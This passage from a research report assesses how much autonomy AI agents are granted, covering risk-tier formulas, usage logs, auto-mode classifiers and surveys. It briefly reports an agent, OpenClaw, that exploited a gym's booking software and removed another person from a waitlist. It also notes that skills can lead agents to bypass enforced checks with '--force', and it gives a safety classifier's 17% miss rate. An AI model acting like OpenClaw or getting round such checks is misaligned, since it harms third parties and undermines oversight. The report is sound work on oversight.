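The cap on tools is meant to keep a harmless agent with many tools from looking dangerous. One agent in the simulated inventory has 60 tools that only read documents. Adding up the tools would put it near the top tier, but with the cap it scores 9.2. Narayanan and Nagaraj show that tools cannot lift an agent out of Tier 3 if its impact and autonomy are negligible. They say this proves that the number of tools alone can never raise an agent's tier, but their own inventory contains a counterexample. A collateral valuation agent scores 12.6 from impact and autonomy and 3.2 from tools. Its total of 15.8 puts it in Tier 2, but without the tools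 it would be in Tier 3.

Multiplying impact by autonomy creates a more worrying problem. If a person approves every action, *A* is 1, and the highest possible score is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14. An agent that makes irreversible trades would then be in the lowest tier however much money was at stake, based on approvals that nobody has tested. The impact scale also partly double-counts oversight, since Narayanan and Nagaraj give a 10 only to systems that act without human confirmation.

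*KYA* (2026) weighs oversight differently, adding up points on a scale from 0 to 100. An agent with no human governance gets 30 points for that alone, the largest single item. In the worked example, an agent that reviews loan risks scores 77, which is "high". Because the points are added, the 30 points don't shrink when the stakes are low, whereas they would if the factors were multiplied. Some combinations of factors raise the total further. The weights in both formulas are the designers' choices. Narayanan and Nagaraj tested theirs only in a simulation with 17 invented agents, which can show that the arithmetic works but not that agents with higher scores cause more harm.

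### Measuring inside the model

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes measuring a system's agency, which no settings file contains, along three dimensions. Preference rigidity is how consistently the system keeps the same preferences across tasks. Independent operation is how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions instead of asking for clarification. Goal persistence is how far it keeps pursuing a goal after its first attempts fail.

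They would measure each with a linear probe, a simple statistical model that estimates a property from the numbers inside a language model as it runs. The same technique could then raise or lower the property by adding a suitable direction to those numbers. They prefer this to watching outputs because a deceptive agent might manipulate them. Regulators could use the readings to set limits for particular industries or an absolute ceiling, and insurers could use them to set premiums.

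Boddy and Joseph have not built the probes. They rely on earlier work in which researchers found and adjusted a model's internal estimate of its user's age, gender, education and economic status. They say their approach still needs empirical validation. Even if it works, it would measure a propensity rather than what the deployer permits.

### One coding agent, two configurations

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a fault in an online shop. The agent can read and edit files and run commands, and it stops after 200 steps. In the first configuration, it works on a copy of the shop in a container without internet access, and the programmer sees and approves every edit and command. In the second, it works on the live server, with access to the internet and the customer database, and nobody approves its edits or commands. It writes a log, and the programmer can shut it off but cannot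 send it messages.

On the scale of Feng and colleagues, the second configuration is level 5. The first is harder to place. Approval before every action is a level 1 control, and they say that an agent in this position has low autonomy. But at level 1 the user also plans the work, while here the agent does, which belongs to level 3 or above. A rater who goes by the names of the user's roles could even choose level 4, "approver", because the programmer only approves. Level 1 seems closest to what they intend.

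On the attributes that Cihon and colleagues use, the ratings for environment and human in the loop rise from lower to higher, and the rating for observability rises from lower to middle. Orchestration stays at middle because of the step limit. Actions stay at higher because the agent can run any code in both cases.

The bank formula needs some judgment. In the container, the agent produces a repair that a person will accept or reject, which matches the description of an impact of 5. The tools score 5.5 there and 8 on the live server, where commands can do irreversible damage. For the live server, a rater who chooses an impact of 8 gets a score of 27.2 and Tier 2, while a rater who chooses 9 gets 30.2 and Tier 1, which brings the heaviest testing.

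Neither configuration gets a rating on Boddy and Joseph's dimensions. Both use the same model, so the readings would differ only to the extent that the instructions and surroundings changed the model's internal state.

Both the approvals and the environment changed between the two configurations. Changing them one at a time makes the disagreements easier to see.

| | Container, all approved | Container, none approved | Live server, all approved | Live server, none approved |
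|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-role level | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Environment (code inspection) | Lower | Lower | Higher | Higher |
| Human in the loop (code inspection) | Lower | Higher | Lower | Higher |
| Bank risk score, out of 38 | 5.2 | 17.2 | 8.0 | 27.2 |
| Bank risk tier | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The user-role level stays the same when the agent moves to the live server. The bank score changes, but it still rates the unsupervised agent in the container as more than twice as risky as the supervised agent on the live server. That seems backwards, because the worst outcome in the container is a ruined copy and a bad repair that the programmer can reject, while on the live server a single careless approval could delete the customer records. The ranking makes sense only if the programmer catches nearly every harmful action, and nobody can tell that from the configuration. Code inspection avoids this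 mistake because it doesn't rank the two, but for the same reason it doesn't tell an assessor which to worry about.

The bank formula also fits coding agents poorly because it counts declared tools. The ability to run any command counts as one tool, worth 5 points, although a single command can replace a dozen narrower tools. Code inspection handles this better, since running arbitrary code gets the top score for actions.

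People who build coding agents have made simpler scales. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform with three autonomy levels: assist, approve and autopilot. On this scale, the first configuration is "approve" and the second is "autopilot". The platform's default is also "approve", but it lets the agent edit files in the user's project without asking. Writes elsewhere in the user's home directory always need approval, because the agent could otherwise change its own permission settings. So "approve" covers both an agent that must ask before every edit and one that must ask before only some edits. A rater would learn more from the permissions for each type of action.

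*Soei* (2026) proposes autonomy levels from 0 to 4 and requires evidence for each. The first configuration is about level 1, where the agent edits files and a person approves the edits. The second has the freedom of level 4, unattended delivery, but the scale reserves that level for agents with signed records of what they produced and automatic demotion if their results get worse. The shop's agent has neither, so it has more autonomy than the scale supports, which none of the other ratings shows.

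### Whether raters agree

Cihon and colleagues tested agreement by having three researchers score the ten applications. Overall kappa was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. By attribute, it was 0.67 for orchestration, 0.65 for human in the loop, 0.60 for environment, 0.47 for observability and 0.30 for actions. They attribute the low figure for actions to custom tools, which are hard to trace in code. The figure may also be partly an artefact, because kappa tends to fall when nearly every case gets the same score, and eight of the ten applications were rated "higher" on actions. However, seven were rated "higher" on environment, where kappa was twice as high, and ten applications are too few to support a firmer conclusion.

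No comparable test turned up for the five user-role levels or for the bank formula. The closest check for the levels is by Staufer and colleagues, where a second annotator reviewed all 1,350 entries and found discrepancies in 37. That rate is low, but the entries ranged from release dates to safety tests, and reviewing an answer is easier than producing one independently.

Raters may disagree about level 4, because it depends on what counts as a consequential action. For *DelegationBench* (2026), three annotators labelled 156 scenarios by whether an agent should act, ask, refuse or give a fourth kind of response. Their agreement was 0.44 on a scale similar to kappa, and 0.54 when the only choice was between acting and not acting. If people differ this much about when an agent should stop, two raters could easily differ about whether its design makes it stop in the right places.

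### What a setting means

Even raters who agree can be wrong about what a setting does. In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) scanned 2,660 public coding-agent setups on GitHub and found that 165 of them (6.2%) approve broad classes of commands or tools in advance. Their scanner had at first flagged more because it treated blanket approval of "find", a command that searches for files but can also run other programs, as permission to run anything. According to the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, such approval does not cover the uses of "find" that run programs or delete files. A second program, written to check the scanner, had made the same mistake. Correcting the scanner removed 62 findings.

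One of the researchers reviewed the findings by hand and agreed with the original labels 93% of the time (kappa 0.76). Kappa was only 0.23 for the 157 cases that had needed a language model's judgment, so configuration scans at this scale are reliable mainly where the answer is obvious.

Another difficulty is that some approvals exist only as a sentence in the agent's instructions. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) distinguishes these from approvals that the surrounding software enforces. A skill is a reusable package of instructions that a user can download. It can cancel a written instruction to ask first, or lead an agent to bypass an enforced check, for instance by telling it to add "--force" to a command. If the approvals in the container were only written instructions, the agent could lose its level 1 rating when the programmer installed a skill, even if the permission settings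 stayed the same.

Kapner and colleagues separate three questions for an assessor: whether a setting exists, what it means in the software, and whether a deployment uses it. Their scan shows which settings exist, and the documentation helps establish what they mean. They did not measure use, so a setup that approves every command in advance may belong to a student who tried it once or to a firm that runs it ten thousand times a day.

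## What usage logs show about granted autonomy

Companies that run AI agents for customers log what people type, what the agents do and when somebody steps in. An assessor can use these logs to count how often people actually use a permissive setting, which a scan of configuration files cannot show. The fullest published analysis, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), covers millions of interactions. It concludes that people give Anthropic's models less autonomy than the models could handle, and that experienced users approve fewer actions one by one but still keep watch. However, the counts are also consistent with other explanations.

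### Whole sessions and single actions

Anthropic used data from two sources, Claude Code and its public API. Because Anthropic runs Claude Code, it can follow sessions from start to finish and measure how long the agent works alone and when users interrupt, but almost all of the work is software engineering. The public API, through which other companies build Claude into their own products, covers thousands of customers and many kinds of work. Anthropic cannot reliably link API requests into sessions, so it analysed a random sample of 998,481 individual tool calls, each with the instructions and conversation that preceded it.

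A sample of tool calls gives the most weight to the busiest agents. A coding agent that edits files 200 times counts 200 times as much as a booking agent that makes one reservation. Percentages from the API are therefore percentages of tool calls, and the percentages of agents or customers could be quite different.

Privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from reading the underlying data, so Claude judged how complex each task was and whether a person took part, and rated each action's risk and independence from 1 to 10. Anthropic checked these judgments against internal data where it could. Turn lengths come straight from Claude Code's records, so Claude didn't have to judge them.

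### How long the agent works before it stops

A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was similarly stable. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

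This measure of autonomy has declined somewhat since mid-January. Anthropic suggests that the mix of users changed as their number doubled between January and mid-February, and that people returned from the holidays to more tightly defined work. If so, changes in who used the product and what they used it for could also explain part of the rise before January.

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* provides data on Claude Code use from outside Anthropic. Jellyfish, which sells software for managing engineering teams, used telemetry (automatic usage records) from companies' Claude Code sessions in spring 2026. The paper reports a median of one minute, a 99th percentile of 27 minutes and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes.

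The 94 minutes is about twice Anthropic's January figure, but this doesn't show a doubling, because Jellyfish had different users and counted differently. Jellyfish counts in whole minutes with a minimum of one, so its median is the lowest value possible. It also includes time when the agent is idle. In a small sample of the longest runs, two agents were unattended for hours but did very little. One ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and release process, and the other checked something every ten minutes and produced nothing.

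Jellyfish also reports that 83% of the longest turns had low supervision, meaning that a person was active for at most 30% of the time, compared with 9% of turns below the 90th percentile in length. Part of this difference follows from the definitions. A turn is the time between two human inputs, so the longer it lasts, the smaller the human share must be. The amount of code added is more informative. Long turns with low supervision added about 11,800 lines on average, net of deletions. Somebody may review that code later, although there is a lot of it to review.

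Turn length also depends on which product the user chooses. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compared two products from the AI company Perplexity, using sessions that opened with nearly identical requests. Search worked on its own for 33 seconds per session. Computer, which carries out tasks from end to end, worked for 26 minutes, about 47 times as long, on what was apparently the same task.

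### Trust, capability or both

The 99.9th percentile of turn duration rose smoothly across model releases. Anthropic argues that it would have jumped at each release if capability alone determined how long turns last. It infers that several factors contributed, including growing trust among heavy users, more ambitious tasks and product improvements.

A smooth rise in turn length is weaker evidence against a capability explanation than it seems. Users don't all switch models on release day, and Anthropic says that it improves the product daily, so a jump in capability could appear in the data as a gradual rise. Trust also depends on capability. Someone who lets the agent run for an hour because its last ten half-hour runs went well is responding to what the model can do, with a delay. If better models lengthened turns by earning users' trust over time, we would expect a gradual rise.

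In Jellyfish's data, the 99.9th percentile for Claude Opus 4.6 stayed between about 70 and 100 minutes, while the figure for Opus 4.7 rose above 150 minutes during early adoption and then settled near 90. A release can therefore change this percentile abruptly, but capability cannot explain the later fall because the model was the same throughout. Early adopters were probably trying the new model on their biggest jobs.

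Anthropic's second piece of evidence comes from its own staff's use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic takes this as a further sign of unused autonomy, but a simpler explanation fits at least as well, which is that the agent got better and needed less help. *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark that turns real coding sessions into repeatable tests with a simulated user, supports the simpler explanation, since better-performing agents needed less correction from the user.

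Comparing people who use similar models over the same period is a better way to isolate the role of users. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. During one week in June 2026, 67% of users at client organisations and 64% of individual users never had two agents working at once. Among OpenAI's own workers, the figure was 11%. Johnston and colleagues argue that if use depended only on capability, it would look similar wherever the same model was available. But OpenAI's workers also have no usage limits and have many colleagues to learn from, so trust is only one possible explanation for the difference.

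Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a follow-up from June, covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and counts actions, which avoids the problems with clock time. Each prompt set off about 10 actions on average, with about five for users whom Claude rated as novices at the task and about 12 for experts. Experts also do different work, but each step on the five-point expertise scale still went with 9% more actions when the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family were held constant. That compounds to roughly 40% more actions from novice to expert, which is much less than the raw gap but still substantial.

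Users and their circumstances therefore affect how much autonomy a model exercises. None of these studies can show how much of the growth over time came from users and how much from models, because both changed together.

### Why nobody can size the overhang by subtraction

Anthropic uses the term "deployment overhang" for the gap between the autonomy models can handle and the autonomy they exercise. If the gap is large, changes in people's settings and habits could make agents much more autonomous without any new model. Assessors who retest only when a new model is released would miss this increase.

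To illustrate the gap, Anthropic contrasts METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 with a 99.9th-percentile turn of about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, and the difference between them, a little over four hours, is not a meaningful measure of the overhang.

METR's five-hour figure measures how long a task takes a human, while the 42-minute figure measures how long the agent runs. An agent that finishes a five-hour human task in 20 minutes has used its whole time horizon in a 20-minute turn. Anthropic sells a fast mode for Opus 4.6 that produces text 2.5 times as quickly, which would shorten a 45-minute turn made up entirely of text generation to 18 minutes without changing the work or the supervision. Jellyfish Research confuses the two measures when it concludes from METR's trend that agents will be able to run for four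 hours on a single task by the end of 2026.

A user who keeps a model well below its 50% time horizon may also be acting sensibly, because failures do more harm in real work than in tests. That gap should not count as autonomy the model could handle.

A fairer comparison would use estimates of how long a person would need for the tasks users hand over. Johnston and colleagues used a classifier to make such estimates for a small sample of individual Codex users. The share who made at least one request estimated to take an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. The share with at least one request of an hour or more rose from 35% to 70% over the same period.

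These figures are at least in METR's unit, and they suggest that users' ambitions grew quickly. But they measure requests rather than completed tasks, and a user who asks for eight hours of work may step in twenty times before it is done. To measure the overhang, researchers would have to give agents comparable tasks under different amounts of supervision and see how much they could reduce supervision before the results got worse.

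### Approving less, interrupting more

Claude Code originally asked for approval before every command and file change, unless the user changed the settings. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full auto-approve. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions.

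Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise interprets this as oversight changing form rather than disappearing.

Some interruptions are clearly supervision. In one session from *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of real coding sessions, a user asked the agent to update a README file, which holds a project's introductory notes. The agent started running installation commands, and the user stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

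But interruptions could also rise while people pay less attention. With auto-approve on, users can no longer stop the agent by refusing an action and have to interrupt it instead, so some of what used to be refusals will now appear as interruptions. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more human input, as Anthropic acknowledges. And both rates are averages over everyone with a given amount of experience, so the people who interrupt most may not be the ones who switched approvals off.

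Users often interrupt Claude for reasons other than catching mistakes. When Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by reason, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, users already had enough help to continue alone, and in a further 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves.

Anthropic counts both falling interventions by its own staff and rising interruptions by customers as good signs. The measures differ (one is per session, the other per turn), so both readings could be right. But since either a rise or a fall can be good news, interpreting the rate also requires knowing how many turns should have been interrupted. An interruption rate of 9% would be excellent if 10% of turns went wrong and users stopped most of those, but poor if 30% went wrong. A reviewer could estimate how many turns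 should have been interrupted by checking a sample of those that nobody stopped.

Claude also limits its own autonomy by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to ask at the right moment. If a deployer switched to a model that asks less, exercised autonomy would rise even though the deployer had not granted any more.

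### Human involvement across the API

Outside Claude Code, Anthropic had to rely on Claude's assessment of individual tool calls. It found some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of calls on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler or searching for unknown security flaws. Anthropic thinks the gap probably arises because approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and because complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users.

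Across the whole sample, 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. A person appeared to be involved in 73%, and 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound because Claude sometimes concluded that a person was involved in a conversation that nobody was steering. This can happen when the conversation contains text written by people, as when an agent moderates an online forum. When Claude concluded that no person was involved, manual checks showed that it was nearly always right. Correcting the errors would lower the 73%, 87% and 67% estimates, but the last two might not fall by the same amount, so the true gap between simple and complex tasks could be wider or narrower than 20 points.

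The bound applies only to what was visible to Claude. A customer's staff may review an agent's work later in a system Anthropic can't access, in which case the true share would be higher. "Involvement" is also a loose term that covers both approving the action and merely taking part in the conversation.

An irreversible share of 0.8% comes to about 8,000 actions in this sample alone. An assessor would most want to know how many of those had no person involved. That number cannot be calculated from the two percentages, which are consistent with anything from none of the 8,000 to all of them.

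The risk scores have similar gaps. Most actions scored low, and few combined high risk with high autonomy. The riskiest groups of actions included hiding code that steals access keys, moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory and retrieving patients' medical records. Anthropic believes that many of the most alarming cases were security tests, but it cannot distinguish tests from real use. To protect customers' privacy, its system also leaves out any group of actions that only a few customers perform, which could hide the unusual, dangerous deployments that matter for loss of control.

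### What people hand to a browser agent

In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) examined what people delegate outside software engineering. They studied the agent in Perplexity's Comet web browser, which can operate websites, email and calendars for the user. They drew on hundreds of millions of queries from July to October 2025 and classified every agent request from a random sample of 100,000 people who used the agent.

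A request counted only if the agent took control of the browser or acted on an outside application. Web searches didn't count, because they only exchange information. Anthropic's broader definition covers any system with tools that let it act, including tools for running code.

Most requests were mundane. Productivity tasks made up 36% and learning 21%, and the most common single task was help with course exercises, at 9%. Personal use accounted for 55% of requests, professional use for 30% and education for 16%. The sites are better evidence of access than the tasks. Email services accounted for 11% of requests and LinkedIn for 9%, and an agent can send messages in the user's name on both.

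The study does not measure how people supervised the agent. Yang and colleagues warn against using it to judge the balance between automation and assistance, because a user may split up a task and delegate only parts of it. They also excluded business accounts and the rare requests that triggered more than one browser-control or application call, and some of those requests may have been among the more autonomous. The sample consists of early adopters, and the average user in the first group to get access made nine times as many agent requests as the average user in the last.

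The Indian Express adds that a record of delegated tasks cannot show which tasks people were unwilling to delegate. The newspaper also describes an Australian man who asked an agent called OpenClaw, running on Claude, to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent exploited flaws in the gym's software, made reservations weeks before booking opened and removed another person from the list. Under the classification used for the Comet requests, this would count as one personal request about a reservation, which would be correct but would omit the exploit, the early reservations and the other person's removal.

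### What an approval rate means after auto mode

Approval fatigue occurs when people see so many approval requests that they stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of approval prompts. The software vendor Hyrax relays a later Anthropic figure of 97%, along with the finding that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes before it starts work. Hyrax infers that people read plans carefully and click through prompts by reflex. That may be so, but the difference could also arise because people expect to revise plans and most single commands are harmless.

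A high approval rate alone does not prove reviewer fatigue. If 999 out of 1,000 proposed actions are fine, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. Users' accounts are better evidence. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the actions had gone through on auto-approve, which some users switch on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information to judge the action (some reports fall into both groups). For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

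*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, likewise warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust. The rise in auto-approve from 20% to over 40% of sessions may therefore include users who are tired of the prompts as well as users who trust Claude more. A permission granted out of fatigue can also stay in effect after the fatigue has passed. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that "always allow" options reduce fatigue but silently widen what an agent can do without review.

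Anthropic responded by handing the approvals to another model. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the feature in March as a research preview. In auto mode, Claude can read files and edit them within the project without any check. Riskier actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier that either allows or blocks them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. After a block, the agent tries to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, it stops and a person has to decide.

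In Anthropic's tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and let through 17% of dangerous ones. The second figure comes from 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so they leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

These error rates show that an approval rate is a poor measure of review quality. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions and 10 are dangerous.

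| Reviewer | Actions blocked | Dangerous actions caught | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who rejects 7% at random | 700 | 0.7 | 93% |
| Classifier with the published error rates | 48 | 8.3 | 99.5% |
| Perfect reviewer | 10 | 10 | 99.9% |

The inattentive person has the lowest approval rate and catches almost nothing. A real reviewer would do better than chance, but the 93% figure alone isn't enough to tell how much better.

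Auto mode can increase oversight for some users and reduce it for others. Someone who used to skip all permission checks now has a classifier checking the riskier actions. Auto mode also suspends some standing permissions, such as blanket approval of shell commands. For someone who read every prompt carefully, Anthropic concedes that switching is "arguably a regression", and it does not recommend auto mode as a replacement for careful review of high-stakes systems. Both users approve almost nothing by hand after the switch, so a log of manual approvals would no longer distinguish them.

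The change of default matters even more for tracking granted autonomy over time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) announced that auto mode would become the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, and claimed that in testing it caught more dangerous commands than manual review did. An October update extended the default to new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

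In February's data, users had to turn on auto-approve themselves, so doing so was some evidence of trust or fatigue. Under the new default, a beginner can run a first session with hardly any manual approvals without having chosen any setting. Later auto-approval figures therefore can't be compared directly with February's. To track granted autonomy across the change, Anthropic would have to count separately the actions that a person approved, those that the classifier passed, and those that nothing checked.

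## What published agent tools and company surveys show

Companies keep their usage logs private, so outsiders have to use indirect evidence to estimate how much autonomy people give their agents. Two easily available sources are the tools that programmers publish for agents and surveys of managers whose companies use agents. The tools are fairly good evidence of what agents can do and how fast that range is growing. The surveys cover approval and supervision, which relate more directly to how much autonomy companies grant, but the answers are much less reliable.

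### A count of agent tools

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examines tools for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024 for connecting agents to other software. A programmer writes a small program called an MCP server, which offers agents one or more tools. A calendar server, for example, might offer one tool for reading appointments and another for creating them. Any agent that supports MCP can use the server, and many programmers publish theirs.

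Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, searched the code-sharing site GitHub and the server registry Smithery and found 73,338 candidates. Removing duplicates, unrelated code and servers without clearly described tools left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

Claude then sorted the tools by what they let an agent do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, such as by editing a file or sending an email. People with graduate degrees in machine learning labelled samples without seeing Claude's answers, and their labels matched Claude's 81% of the time. Claude also separated narrow tools, such as one that works with a single company's service, from general-purpose ones, such as one that controls a web browser. Agreement on this distinction was lower, at 72%.

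To rate the stakes, Stein used O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Claude matched each tool to one of 18,796 work tasks, each of which belongs to an occupation. Workers in these occupations were surveyed on how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's money or reputation, on a scale from 0 to 100. Stein treats scores above 75 as high stakes and scores from 50 to 75 as medium. These scores rate the job rather than the tool, so a tool that processes medical images can get the rating of a medical occupation even though it can't prescribe anything. Most action tools support medium-stakes occupations, such as systems administration. The main exception is finance, where unusually many action tools support high-stakes occupations.

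Finally, Stein weighted the tools by popularity, using download counts from NPM and PyPI, two registries from which programmers install software. Stein could match these counts to 3,854 servers, about a fifth of the total.

Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among servers published by registered companies, they rose from 21% to 71%. Action tools are only 36% of the tools published, so weighting by downloads makes a large difference. General-purpose tools rose more slowly, from 41% to 50% of downloads, and nearly all downloads of general-purpose servers included some ability to act. People are therefore installing more tools that can change things, often in settings like the open web, where nobody can list every possible action in advance.

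### Why a download is not a use

A download count records installations, but someone may install a server and never use it, or an automated system may reinstall it on every new virtual machine. The count also leaves out stored copies and the ready-made connectors that people add inside a chatbot. Stein warns that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out rather than what companies run every day.

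The 65% figure also depends on counting each installation as one use of every tool on the server. Suppose a document server offers two tools for reading files and eight for editing them, and 1,000 people install it only to get summaries of their files. The method would count 2,000 uses of perception tools and 8,000 of action tools, or 80% action, although no agent edited anything. The 65% reflects the tools that installed servers offer, and agents may have used a very different mix.

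A few servers could also be responsible for much of the trend. On NPM, 13 servers account for 79% of downloads, and on PyPI another 13 account for 43%. Stein acknowledges that misclassifying a few popular servers could affect the results.

The data include no private tools. A bank that connects an agent to its own payment system, for example, has little reason to publish the connection. Stein therefore calls the results a lower bound on the actions available to agents. This is right for the number of tools but not for the 65% share, because action tools could make up a larger or smaller share of private tools than of public ones.

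The most important limit for tracking delegation is that a tool's existence doesn't show whether anyone approves its use. Stein says that an agent's autonomy depends on how people configure the system, not on which tools it has. In Apollo Research's terms, the study measures affordances and leaves out most of the permissions. But one kind of permission often comes with the tool. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unsanctioned agents on company computers, quotes documentation stating that a local MCP server "runs with your user account permissions". Someone who installs a server may therefore give it access to everything they can open.

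Tool counts will probably become less informative. A browser tool counts as one tool whether an agent uses it to order lunch or move money. Agents are also helping to write the tools. The share of new servers with signs of AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Stein expects the method to stop being useful if agents start building private tools whenever they need them.

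### The payments trial

Stein tried the method on financial transactions in a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute and the Bank of England. Regulators worry that agents could make so many risky payments, such as cryptocurrency transfers, so quickly that they would be hard to reverse. The Bank's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* mentions that its Financial Policy Committee has asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets.

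Claude read each server's description and rated its payment tools from 0 to 4. A server gets 0 if it has no payment function, 1 if it only displays invoices or past payments, 2 if it creates a payment request, 3 if it pays through a company such as PayPal, and 4 if it executes the payment directly, for instance on a blockchain. Human checkers agreed with the ratings 83% of the time.

The number of servers that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, about a 34-fold increase. The number of published tools of all kinds grew about 36-fold over the same period, so there is no sign that payments grew faster than the rest. The comparison is rough because one figure counts servers and the other counts tools.

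Stein calls the ratings "autonomy" levels, though they describe what a server makes possible. A company can require a person to confirm every transfer on a level 4 server or let an agent use a level 3 server unattended. The trial also didn't measure how many payments agents made or how much money they moved.

Monitoring published tools can reveal trends well before surveys or interviews would. For example, the cryptocurrency company Coinbase's wallet server appeared on GitHub in January 2025, three months before its official release. Stein suggests using tool monitoring to spot such trends early, then asking particular companies for interviews and usage data. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?* describes a dashboard of monthly tool installations, which others can use to follow the general trend.

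### What managers report about approval

Researchers can use surveys to ask directly about what tool counts miss. In a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers by the security company Illumio, 70% said their AI now decides and acts alone in cases where a person would have had to approve a year earlier. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, roughly three in ten would let an agent run a security investigation or change a live system without anyone checking its work.

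The 70% figure is the most direct survey evidence that deployers are granting more autonomy, but it doesn't measure how much more, or how much they granted before. A firm that now lets an agent reset passwords counts the same as one that now lets it reconfigure the whole network.

Surveys of current practice suggest more caution. When Darktrace, another security company, surveyed security professionals, 14% said AI could act independently in the teams that watch for attacks, while 70% said it could act with human approval. Stein cites a survey of 306 practitioners by Pan and colleagues (2025), in which 68% of those deploying agents typically allowed no more than ten steps before a person intervened. These results are compatible with Illumio's, because a company can drop some approvals and keep many others.

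In a survey of 3,600 business decision-makers by the research firm Vanson Bourne, more than half said their AI could act within defined rules without routine review, or could finish whole processes without human approval. The combined figure hides a large difference between the two, since plenty of ordinary software follows fixed rules without review. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* notes that respondents were describing their own teams, so their answers show only what they think their AI does.

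### How wording changes the answer

Surveys also ask whether companies can see what their agents do, and most of the sponsors sell products that would help. ITWeb's *As agentic AI adoption accelerates, Rubrik warns of growing security gaps* covers a survey of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders by the data-security company Rubrik. Help Net Security's *AI agents have access to key data across the enterprise* (2025) covers an earlier survey by SailPoint, which sells access-management software. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* covers a survey by Salt Labs, part of Salt Security, of more than 380 security and technology professionals.

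| Sponsor | What respondents said they had | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Illumio | Visibility into how AI systems access data and systems | 84% |
| SailPoint | Ability to track and audit all data that agents use or share | 52% |
| Illumio | Ability to see and audit every action an agent takes | 49% |
| Rubrik | Full visibility into the agents in their environment | 23% |
| Salt Labs | Ability to trace a complete path consistently, across all agents | 12.5% |

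The samples differ, but much of the spread probably comes from how demanding the questions are. Salt's question is the strictest. According to the fuller wording in ITmedia's *AIエージェントを「追えない、止められない」 約半数が経験する“暴走”、浮上する3つの盲点*, a company must be able to follow every agent from the first instruction, through its decisions and tool calls, to the final result. A company that can do this for nine agents out of ten fails, as does one that can't do it for any, so some of the other 87.5% may be able to trace most of their agents. *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a much milder result from the security company Palo Alto Networks. Another of Salt's questions is easier to interpret. More than 60% of respondents thought they would need hours or days of manual work to reconstruct what a particular agent did the day before.

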